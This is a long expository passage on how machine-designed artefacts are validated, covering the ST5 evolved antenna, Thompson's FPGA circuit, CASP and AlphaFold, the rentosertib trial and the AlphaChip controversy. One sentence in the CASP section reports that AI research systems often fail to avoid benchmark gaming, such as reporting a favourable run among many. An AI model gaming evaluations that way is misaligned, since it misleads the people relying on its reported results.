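The mission had written its requirements for any antenna, whoever or whatever designed it. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main ones:

| Property | Original requirement |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | Transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at about 7,209 MHz |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic at angles from 40° to 80°, all the way round |
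| Standing wave ratio | Below 1.2 when transmitting, below 1.5 when receiving |
| Size and mass | Fits in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide, under 165 g |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna transmits or receives in a given direction. A gain of 0 dBic matches an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions, and −5 dBic is about a third as strong. An angle of 0° points straight out from the satellite's deck. The standing wave ratio is the highest voltage along the line that feeds the antenna divided by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means no power reflects back from the antenna, 1.2 means just under 1 per cent does, and 1.5 means 4 per cent does.

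Covering such a wide range of angles at two separate frequencies was difficult. Bruce Blevins, who worked for the contractor that built the mission's conventional antenna, estimated that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to go through 100,000 designs.

### How the program bred a wire

The program stored each antenna as a short list of drawing commands. One command added a wire of a given length and thickness, and three others turned the drawing direction about the x, y or z axis. Every antenna began with an upright wire 0.4 cm long. The commands "turn 30° about the z axis, then add 1 cm of wire" would attach a horizontal piece to the top of it. Commands could also split, which made the wire branch. The list described one arm, which the program copied three times, at quarter turns, to complete the antenna.

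To produce new designs, the program changed numbers in the lists at random and combined parts of good lists. A standard simulator, NEC4, calculated how each antenna would perform. The program then scored each antenna by multiplying three penalties together, with a lower score being better. The penalties were for the standing wave ratio, any shortfall in gain, and the number of directions in which the gain was too low.

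The penalties directed the search toward improvements that mattered. For example, a transmitting ratio of 1.3 counted as 1.6, while anything below 1.1 was good enough and counted as 1.1, so a design got no credit for lowering the ratio further.

The team also allowed for differences between the simulation and the real antenna. They set the target gain at 0.5 dBic instead of 0 to leave room for simulator errors. Because nobody can bend wire perfectly, the program simulated each design several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. The satellite's body was too large to simulate every time, so the program modeled it as an infinite flat sheet of metal. The team later re-examined the promising designs on a sheet the size and shape of the real deck.

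### The prototype and the hand-designed helix

Lohn and colleagues built the best four-armed design and measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb radio reflections. They call the antenna "100% compliant", but its measured standing wave ratio was slightly above the limit. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once this was corrected. Their claim of full compliance therefore rested partly on this prediction, which may well be right.

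The contractor, New Mexico State University's Physical Science Laboratory, had designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four spiralling wires. It did not strictly meet the gain requirement either. The mission had also issued a "desired" pattern, with more gain at angles near 90°, and its managers accepted a helix that came closer to that pattern.

When Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered their evolved antenna for an award for human-competitive results in 2004, they wrote that it had met the mission requirements and that the contractor's antenna, a helix, had not. They didn't mention that the managers had accepted the helix. The abstract in the same entry calls the antennas "comparable in performance", which is a fairer description of the evidence at that point. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix, and it didn't need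 a phasing circuit. But it was somewhat hard to make by hand.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

While the four-armed antenna was going through flight-qualification tests, the mission's orbit changed. The satellites would now stay between roughly 300 and 4,500 km instead of climbing to about 35,000 km, and the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40°. The four-armed design could not provide this because its symmetry made the signals from opposite arms cancel straight ahead, at 0°.

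The team switched to a single arm without branches, partly because the branching antennas had been hard to make accurately. Each satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, so they also changed the scoring to penalise gain that varied as the antenna turned. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, the team designed, built and tested two new prototypes within a month of the change. One of them, ST5-33-142-7, met the revised requirements in the Goddard chamber and won approval for flight.

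Engineers also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, since each satellite would carry two:

| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

These differences are large, but the contractor had shaped the helix for the old orbit. The measured patterns that Linden and colleagues print also come from ST5-104.33, a different evolved antenna from the one that flew. The figures are stronger evidence for choosing an evolved antenna for this mission than for a general claim that computers design better antennas than people.

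Each satellite flew with one antenna of each kind. Victor Sank, the mission's communications lead, said in Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space* that the team would have specified evolved antennas in all six positions if they had known about them earlier.

### Qualification and flight

Carlisle and Webb's *Space Technology 5* reports that every component went through a full programme of qualification and acceptance tests before installation. Engineers then tested the assembled satellites for electromagnetic interference, vibration, shock, and heat and cold in a vacuum. They also checked mass and magnetism, because the satellites carried sensitive magnetometers. None of these tests required knowing why the antenna wire was bent as it was, so its odd shape did not call for a special procedure.

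The mission ran for its planned 90 days. Carlisle and Webb say the evolved antennas were in heavy use throughout and "performed very well", but give no measurements of their gain in orbit, so the flight record is good evidence that the antennas did their job but weaker evidence of how well they did it. They report a more precise result for an experimental encoding chip, which handled about 330 million frames of data without a single bit error.

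The same tests missed a fault in the conventionally designed sun sensor, which in orbit sent several pulses per rotation instead of one. The sensor's manufacturer later reproduced the fault on a test unit, and the operators worked around it with software and limits on how the satellites turned.

Linden said that evolved antennas had "nearly always worked as predicted by simulation" from the first test. He worked for a company that sold them, but his claim is credible because the behaviour of a bare wire depends mostly on its shape, and engineers know the equations well. In the search for a later antenna, for NASA's TDRS-C communications satellite, only one of the 23 designs that reached the last stage exceeded the specification in the NEC4 simulator. The team still checked and adjusted that design in a more accurate simulator before building it, and the measurements largely agreed with the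 simulation.

### Thompson's circuit depended on its own chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a search that tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that a user can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells and sought a circuit that would give one steady output for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone.

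Thompson's task, telling two tones apart, was difficult because he provided no clock. Each cell in the circuit responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds. A human designer would normally add a clock or another timing component. Thompson's program played ten half-second bursts of sound to each of 50 circuits, scored how well their outputs separated the tones, and bred the next set from the best. After a few thousand generations, it produced a working circuit.

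Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing cells at a constant value and watching the output. He could fix most of the 100 without any effect. A few cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital circuits try to keep such interactions negligible.

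The circuit also depended on the hardware and temperatures with which it had evolved. It did worse when Thompson loaded its settings into another part of the same chip, and it did not work reliably on other chips of the same model. It worked across the range of about 10°C that the laboratory had experienced during the experiment, but deteriorated outside that range.

The measurements were sound. The circuit did tell the tones apart, and a digital simulator would probably have missed the effects it used. But Thompson didn't test circuits on a second chip or at a higher temperature, so the search did not select against those that would fail under such conditions. The ST5 engineers included that kind of variation in both stages, adding random errors to the simulated wire and applying heat, cold and vibration in the qualification tests. Thompson later scored each circuit on several chips held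 at different temperatures, and evolved a much more robust design.

### Wireless chips from Princeton

A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University has designed wireless chip parts whose shapes are as hard to interpret as the ST5 wire. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*. The method designs the metal structures that carry, filter and combine high-frequency signals, a different problem from arranging the blocks of a digital chip.

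A human designer usually starts from a familiar template, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjusts its dimensions. The Princeton method divides the area into small squares, each of which can be metal or empty. A 16 by 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, and a full electromagnetic simulation of each one is slow. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict how a pattern would behave. A search can use the network to evaluate many patterns and find a design in minutes.

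The search relies on a network that approximates a simulator, which in turn approximates the physics. A full simulation of the chosen pattern can reveal the network's own errors, but finding errors that the simulator shares requires measuring the chip.

The group had chips made, including a broadband millimetre-wave amplifier, and laboratory measurements broadly matched the simulations. Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement that people "cannot really understand" the structures, but that these designs can work better than conventional ones. He also warned of pitfalls that human designers still have to correct, so the method does not yet produce a dependable chip from a specification by itself.

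The measurements justify using the chips that passed, at the frequencies tested. They also give some reason to trust further copies, because how the structures work depends on the shape of their metal, which chip factories reproduce closely. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, relied on small differences between cells that no factory tries to control. An engineer would still want to measure several chips across a range of temperatures before using the design in a product.

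### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Nobody can yet make such measurements for the detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, by Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025). Events such as collisions between black holes produce gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space very slightly. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect these waves by sending laser light along two arms, each 4 km long, and comparing the light that returns, which reveals changes in the arms' length far smaller than a proton.

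The researchers started with a large, flexible grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. Their program adjusted the parts' properties to make the simulated detector more sensitive, within limits such as how much light power the mirrors could take. Parts that had no effect could be removed. The team published 50 of the resulting designs. In simulations, these designs beat the team's benchmark, a planned LIGO upgrade called Voyager. Some have layouts that no expert had proposed.

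The best machine-discovered designs for gravitational-wave detectors could reportedly increase the observable volume of the universe by up to 50 times for some kinds of event. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so these events could be detected about 3.7 times as far away. The gain depends on which signals a detector targets, because a design tuned for the aftermath of neutron star collisions may do little for the lower-frequency waves from heavy black holes.

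All of this evidence comes from a simulator. It shows that a detector with these parts and settings would have the calculated sensitivity if the model is right. Other physicists can confirm this by rerunning the published designs. The model is also good by the field's standards, since researchers use the same kind of software to plan real detectors.

A working detector would have to meet conditions that the calculation assumes. Its operators would need to hold every mirror in position to within a tiny fraction of a wavelength of light, and an unfamiliar layout might be much harder to control. Stray light, imperfect mirror coatings and slow temperature drifts can add noise. Simulations can include some of these problems, but only those someone has thought to model.

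The ST5 team could check its simulator by building a wire antenna and measuring it in a test chamber, and could build another if the first failed. A full-sized gravitational-wave detector costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years to build. Before building one, physicists could repeat the calculations in independently written software, as the TDRS-C team did, and then test the least familiar part of the design on a laboratory bench. A bench experiment could show whether the optical effect is real and controllable, but not whether a detector with arms several kilometres long would reach the predicted sensitivity.

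## Blind tests of protein structures and drugs

Predictions of protein structures are easier to test than designs for giant detectors, because laboratories are measuring structures anyway. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence (the order of the amino acids) is easy, but measuring the shape can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known structures, predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. Nobody could follow how it got from a sequence to a shape, but biologists believed the result because AlphaFold 2 had made its predictions before the answers were public.

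### How CASP hides the answers

The test was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. According to its website (CASP, 2026), the organisers ask laboratories which structures they are about to solve, then give the protein sequences to anyone who wants to compete. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives the usual deadline as three weeks. Until the predictions are in, the laboratories must not reveal the structures in papers, preprints, databases or conference material.

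Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. They cannot compete in the category they judge, and competitors must not contact them directly. The organisers publish every prediction and score.

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. Each amino acid has a central carbon atom, called the alpha carbon. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and count how many alpha carbons end up close to their true positions:

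GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of alpha carbons within 1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and 70 of its alpha carbons are within 1 Å, 85 within 2 Å, 95 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4, or 87.5 out of 100.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the atoms' average squared error. If 95 atoms are wrong by 0.5 Å and a loose tail of five is wrong by 20 Å, the deviation is 4.5 Å, which makes a very good prediction look poor. Its GDT_TS is still 95. But a high GDT_TS doesn't guarantee that every part is right, because the score would also be 95 if the five misplaced atoms were the ones that a drug has to bind to.

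### AlphaFold 2's result in 2020

The fourteenth round, CASP14, ranked competitors by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above or below the average for the same protein. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0, an average of 2.65 per target, and the next group's added up to 92.1, an average of 1.00.

Z-scores only compare competitors with one another, so a group could win easily with poor predictions if the others were worse. But AlphaFold 2's absolute errors were also small. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method, according to DeepMind's paper. Nearly two-thirds of its predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures.

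Experiments have errors, and a protein's shape can vary a little with its surroundings, so even a perfect method would not score 100. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) review the next two rounds, in which the best scores for single proteins hardly rose. They think most predictions have come as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. In the 2024 round, CASP16, an assessor used predictions to suggest corrections to three of the measured structures.

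The hidden answers ruled out several ways of scoring well without a good method. AlphaFold 2 could not have trained on the structures it had to predict. DeepMind could not have tried many versions and reported the one that happened to match, or picked favourable proteins after seeing the results. When a benchmark's answers are published, researchers have to avoid these practices themselves, and the evaluation of AI research systems that Mo describes found that they often do not. AI researchers have since used blind audits to test methods for finding hidden flaws in models.

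Blinding does not make the sample representative. CASP can use only proteins whose structures a laboratory has measured, which leaves out those with no stable shape. The organisers also look for difficult targets, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen new structure would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets. CASP has traditionally separated targets that resemble known structures from those with no detectable relative, so that assessors could see whether a method was mainly adapting known structures.

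### Confidence scores

AlphaFold's predictions are accurate on average, but a biologist who looks up a protein whose structure nobody has measured needs to know whether that particular prediction is right. AlphaFold therefore gives two estimates of the error in each prediction.

The first, pLDDT, gives each amino acid a number from 0 to 100. It predicts the amino acid's score on LDDT, a test of whether its distances to nearby atoms are right. Users generally treat predictions with a pLDDT above 90 as very reliable, and a pLDDT below 50 as a warning that the region may have no fixed shape.

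The second, predicted aligned error, concerns pairs of amino acids. It estimates how many ångströms out of place amino acid x would be if someone lined up the predicted and true structures at amino acid y. Many proteins consist of two compact parts joined by a flexible link. Each part may have a pLDDT above 90 while the predicted aligned error between them is 25 Å. The prediction is then probably right about the shape of each part, but a reader who checked only pLDDT would not know that it is almost no guide to how the two are arranged.

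CASP has tested such estimates by asking competitors to pick the best of many predictions for the same protein. After CASP14, *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reported that a confidence score derived from AlphaFold ranked other groups' predictions better than any method entered in that contest. In CASP16, one team supplied about 8,040 predictions for each protein. For the 24 single proteins whose predictions varied enough for the choice to matter, the prediction AlphaFold 2 rated most confidently typically scored 0.02 below the best one available on the LDDT scale of 0 to 1. Predictions chosen by the best independent methods scored about 0.05 below the best.

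This is good evidence that the scores rank predictions well, but weaker evidence about what a particular score means, especially where two proteins touch. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe accuracy estimates for these interfaces as less well developed. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert AlphaFold's interface scores into probabilities that a predicted interface is good enough by a standard measure. They use isotonic calibration, which compares past scores with past results and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. A user can then read a score as, say, a 70 per cent chance that the interface is good enough, provided the new protein is similar to those used to fit the curve.

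*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI agents that write and run their own code to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

### Using a prediction to solve a crystal

Crystallographers can test a prediction directly against their data, and the test often also gives them the structure they wanted. They shine X-rays through a crystal of the protein and record a pattern of spots. Each spot comes from a wave with a strength and a phase, which is the position of its peaks relative to those of the other waves. Adding up the waves gives a map of electron density, which shows where the atoms are. But a detector records only the strength of each spot, so the phases are missing.

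Molecular replacement borrows the phases from a similar structure:

1. A program tries the similar structure in different orientations and positions in the crystal and looks for the placement that best explains the measured spots.
2. It calculates what phases that structure would produce.
3. It combines those phases with the measured strengths to make a density map.
4. The crystallographer changes the model to fit the map, recalculates the phases and repeats the process.

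*An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* explains that before AlphaFold, crystallographers usually needed a measured structure of a related protein for the first step in solving a new one. They can now use a prediction instead. The method usually requires an error below about 1.5 Å, so if it works, the prediction must have been close to the true structure. If the prediction is badly wrong, the electron density map usually makes no sense and the model never fits the data.

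Because the first phases come from the prediction, the first map tends to look like the prediction even where the prediction is wrong. Crystallographers therefore look for features in the map that are missing from the model. They also set aside some of the spots, typically 5 to 10 per cent, as a held-out test and never use them to adjust the model. If the model's fit to the other spots improves but its fit to these does not, the crystallographer is probably fitting noise.

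*AlphaFold two years on* describes a large trial of this approach by Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues. They took 215 recently solved structures for which other laboratories had obtained the phases through extra experiments, probably because molecular replacement had failed. With AlphaFold predictions, molecular replacement worked for 208 of them, and automatic refinement then produced a high-quality model in 87 per cent of cases. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* introduces PredictAndBuild, software that feeds each improved model back to AlphaFold for a new prediction.

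The 208 successes show that the predictions were right overall, but an error of 1.5 Å leaves plenty of room for wrong details. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues also looked for these by comparing predictions with experimental density maps. A map is a more direct check than a published structure, which is itself an interpretation of a map.

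Many predictions matched the maps remarkably closely, but others did not, even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were very high. Some were distorted over their whole length or had two parts at the wrong angle, and some had local mistakes in the backbone or in the side chains that stick out from it. Terwilliger and colleagues advise biologists to treat predictions as very useful hypotheses and to confirm details by experiment, especially those that depend on something missing from AlphaFold's input, such as a metal ion or a drug bound to the protein.

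This is close to Duede's view that a network's output needs separate justification. But a biologist who only wants to know roughly where a protein's two halves join can often rely on CASP's record and a good confidence score, as Durán and Formanek would allow. A chemist fitting a drug into a protein's pocket needs further evidence, because an error of 1 or 2 Å can spoil the design.

### Where AlphaFold's success did not carry over

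CASP16 tested the same kind of technology on several harder problems. It received more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups, most of which used some version of AlphaFold.

| Task | Result in CASP16 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Probably near the limit set by experimental error, except for some large ones |
| Protein complexes | Typical score of about 0.8 out of 1 for predicting which parts touch |
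| Antibodies and nanobodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight, even for the best group |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions within 1 Å |
| RNA with no known relative | Almost all predictions poor |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | A previously unknown shape predicted accurately in one case out of ten |

When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. AlphaFold usually works partly because it can find these pairs by comparing related sequences from many species. Antibodies are difficult because an antibody and the virus it attacks have no shared history of such paired mutations.

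Small molecules matter most for drug design. Researchers conventionally count a prediction as a success if its error is within 2.5 Å, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding what to make next would want 1 Å. AlphaFold 3 beat every competing group with a median error just over 1 Å, although some of its predictions were badly wrong. The test was fairly easy because it mostly used well-known drug targets and compounds that resembled ones in public databases.

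Competitors also had to predict how strongly each small molecule binds. Their predictions had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, which means they would put two randomly chosen molecules in the right order about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions did not improve in a second round, when competitors were given the measured structures, so even a perfect structure would not have enabled these methods to predict accurately how well a drug binds.

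Some regions of proteins have no fixed shape. AlphaFold still draws them, usually as loose ribbons with low confidence scores (pLDDT), and a reader who ignores the scores can mistake the ribbons for real structures. Other proteins switch between two or more shapes, and AlphaFold often predicts only one. CASP16 tested predictions of a short flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Competitors could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how common each was, but none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement used to judge them.

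AlphaFold's success is also little evidence that it can predict the effects of mutations. A single changed amino acid can make a protein unstable and cause disease, but AlphaFold often predicts almost the same shape with or without the change. There have been exceptions, such as in 2022, when several CASP groups correctly predicted that one mutation would make two copies of a protein exchange parts.

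Networks such as AlphaFold 3 are called co-folding models because they predict a protein's structure together with the molecules bound to it. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether four of them made predictions consistent with basic physics. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, and changed the amino acids that hold it in place. In one version they substituted glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attraction to ATP. In another they filled the binding pocket with bulky phenylalanine. The models still tended to put ATP in its old position, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

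The altered enzymes were very artificial, and a real one might not fold at all, so the test gives little indication of how often co-folding models go wrong in normal use. But it does suggest that the models relied partly on memorized positions of ATP in similar proteins, which could still produce good scores on familiar targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which accuracy fell dramatically for unfamiliar combinations of protein and molecule.

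### CASP17 and the search for harder targets

The organisers designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around these weaknesses. In their call for targets, they told laboratories that a structure probably wasn't worth submitting if AlphaFold 3 could already model it well. Average scores from CASP17 will therefore be hard to compare with earlier ones, since a fall could simply mean that the targets were harder.

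The CASP17 organizers also kept a change from CASP16 that made the test more realistic. In earlier rounds, organizers had told competitors how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a biologist studying a new complex may not know. In CASP16 they withheld these numbers at first, and many groups worked them out for about 70 per cent of the targets, usually from related complexes. In CASP17 they again withheld the numbers in the first stage and gave them in the second.

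The organisers scheduled the results for release just before the conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day the Chinese news agency Xinhua published an article, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), about a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes such as antibodies bound to their targets. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of the structures they produce.

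The article relies on information from the supercomputing centre and gives rankings without accuracy scores. The first place for immune complexes is the most interesting result because CASP had called them a major area of failure for deep learning. However, the ranking alone does not show that the problem is close to solved, since every group could have done badly.

### Why a randomised trial needs no mechanism

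Doctors accepted useful drugs long before anyone could explain how they worked, and randomised trials let them do this safely. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a placebo, an identical-looking treatment with no active ingredient. On average, this makes the two groups alike in age, severity of disease and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got the drug, so their hopes cannot easily affect the result. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the drug probably caused the difference.

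None of these steps depends on where the drug came from. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, cites analyses in which about 40 per cent of drugs that originated with AI passed phase 2, the stage that looks for early signs of benefit. Other drugs pass at roughly the same rate. Two early AI drugs that failed were Exscientia's EXS-21546 for cancer and BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 for dermatitis.

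### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients survive three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, whose doctors led the drug's main trial.

To develop the drug, the company Insilico Medicine first used an AI system to pick out TNIK, an enzyme that helps drive scarring, as something a drug might usefully block. It then used a generative system to design molecules that would block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the generative system looked for molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a particular amino acid in TNIK and fill a deep pocket beside it.

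*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug, rentosertib. The developers tested the drug in animals, then for safety in 78 healthy volunteers. Because they had found the target first, rentosertib came with an explanation of how it should work, unlike Thompson's circuit. The explanation gave the company a reason to run a trial, but the trial would have been just as informative without it.

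In the phase 2a trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to four groups of nearly equal size. Three groups took the drug for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo for the same period. Patients could stay on their usual medicines. The researchers mainly wanted to see whether the drug was safe and tolerable, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

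Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of 118.7 mL. This is encouraging because lung function normally declines in this disease, and existing drugs only slow the decline. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, also mentions lower blood levels of several substances linked to scarring. Insilico Medicine presented these reductions as support for the drug's proposed mechanism but described the analysis as exploratory.

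Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual results could shift an average considerably. With three drug groups and one placebo group, a drug group would have the best average about three times in four even if the drug did nothing. The best result Buntz reports came from the highest single dose, where one might expect the largest effect. That is more persuasive, but it could also happen by chance. Patients who were not taking standard drugs for scarring gained 187.8 mL, but that subgroup was even smaller.

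Only 12 of the 18 patients (67 per cent) on the highest single dose finished the course, compared with 88 per cent of those on placebo. Dropouts can distort a comparison that randomisation had made fair. Suppose, for illustration, that the 12 who finished gained 150 mL each and the six who left would have lost 100 mL each. The average change would be a gain of 150 mL among those who finished, but only 67 mL across the whole group. Researchers can estimate the missing results statistically, but the estimates depend on assumptions about why people left.

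Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver injury or impaired liver function, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the standard drugs. The researchers noted that the groups were small, the follow-up was short, and all the patients lived in China and had similar ethnic backgrounds. They called the results encouraging enough for further study. Forced vital capacity is also a proxy for what patients want, which is to breathe more easily and live longer, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps with either.

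Insilico planned a second phase 2a trial, with 60 patients in the United States. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in GENESIS-IPF-3, a trial in phase 3, the stage meant to confirm that a drug works. The company calls it the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI.

The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, shows how much more evidence doctors usually want at this stage. AJMC (2025) reported that the trial enrolled 1,177 patients in 36 countries and measured their lung function over 52 weeks. The rentosertib trial was less than one-sixteenth that size. Groups 16 times as large would have about a quarter as much chance variation in their averages, and a year is long enough to see whether an early gain lasts.

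## Independent comparison and records of use

Biologists could settle most arguments about AlphaFold with the results of CASP, a contest in which outsiders chose the proteins and hid the answers. Chip designers had no such contest when Google researchers reported in 2021 that an AI system could lay out parts of a computer chip as well as people or better. Google has since used the system's layouts in several generations of its chips, but outsiders who ran the published code found that older methods usually did better.

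A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a control unit. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a block contains macros, which are memory components, and standard cells, which are simple logic gates. Macros are much larger than standard cells and far fewer. Good macro placement keeps the wires short, saves power and lets signals arrive on time. Equivalence checking can confirm that a circuit still computes the right function, but a slow, power-hungry layout can also pass. Showing that a placement method is better requires comparing it with the alternatives.

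In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) designed chip layouts using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. They reported that, on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU, the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers on all the key measures. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

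### The proxy cost

Working out the full wiring of a block takes too much computing to repeat after every attempt, so AlphaChip learns from a proxy. It puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler program then positions clusters of standard cells by treating their connections as springs, and AlphaChip receives a reward that is higher when this cost is lower:

cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

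The program estimates the wire that a connection needs by drawing the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adding its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), this gives 3 + 5 = 8. The wirelength term averages these estimates and scales them to the size of the block. The density term averages the density of the fullest 10 per cent of grid cells, and the congestion term averages the highest 5 per cent of estimates of how crowded the wiring will be. The weights γ and λ set how much these last two terms count.

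The formula does not include power or timing, although the *Nature* paper claimed improvements in both. AlphaChip can improve them only to the extent that a lower proxy cost tends to correlate with better power and timing in the finished chip.

### Partial code and an open reimplementation

According to the *Nature* paper, the code would be available on reasonable request, and Google published a version called Circuit Training in January 2022. Google released two essential parts, the spring-based placer and the program that calculates the proxy cost, only in compiled form, which outsiders could run but not read. It kept the TPU blocks secret, so nobody outside the company could repeat the main experiment.

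Google also had an internal dispute over AlphaChip. Satrajit Chatterjee and colleagues had drafted a paper, *Stronger Baselines*, which argued that simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip when properly set up. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and keeps trying random moves and swaps. At first it accepts many changes that make the layout worse, which helps it escape dead ends, but it accepts fewer of them as it goes on. The *Nature* paper had used this method as a baseline and reported that AlphaChip beat it.

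Google declined to publish the draft and fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful dismissal and alleged that the claims about AlphaChip were fraudulent. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny any misconduct. They cite a Google investigator's sworn declaration that the person who raised the allegation had admitted having no evidence of fraud. They also cite an internal committee's finding that the draft's experiments did not support its conclusions.

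*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough attempt at an outside comparison. With help from Google engineers, the group at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what the two compiled parts did and wrote open versions of them. The group also found that the code differed from the original paper. The paper set both weights in the proxy cost to 0.01, while the code used 1 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and the engineers recommended 0.5 for both. The original paper also did not mention that the code needed a starting position for every component, which came from a commercial design tool.

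The researchers ran six tests, using three open chip designs in two manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's code in four of them. Human experts produced better finished layouts for the two larger designs. When the researchers replaced the useful starting positions with meaningless ones in one test, AlphaChip's layouts needed noticeably more wire.

In June 2023 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined these results with those of *Stronger Baselines* in a broader critique, *The False Dawn*. Markov (2023) pointed out that the six-hour figure left out AlphaChip's training time on 20 other blocks. He added that five test blocks were too few for such noisy measurements, and that the *Nature* paper did not describe the skill or effort of the human designers AlphaChip had beaten. Readers can check these objections against the *Nature* paper,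 but his conclusion that other methods are better depends on the two studies he combined.

### How *Nature* responded

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper warning readers that its editors were investigating concerns about the performance claims. A day later the journal retracted the accompanying commentary by Kahng, who had also been one of the paper's reviewers. He had changed his assessment, according to the retraction notice as reported in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*.

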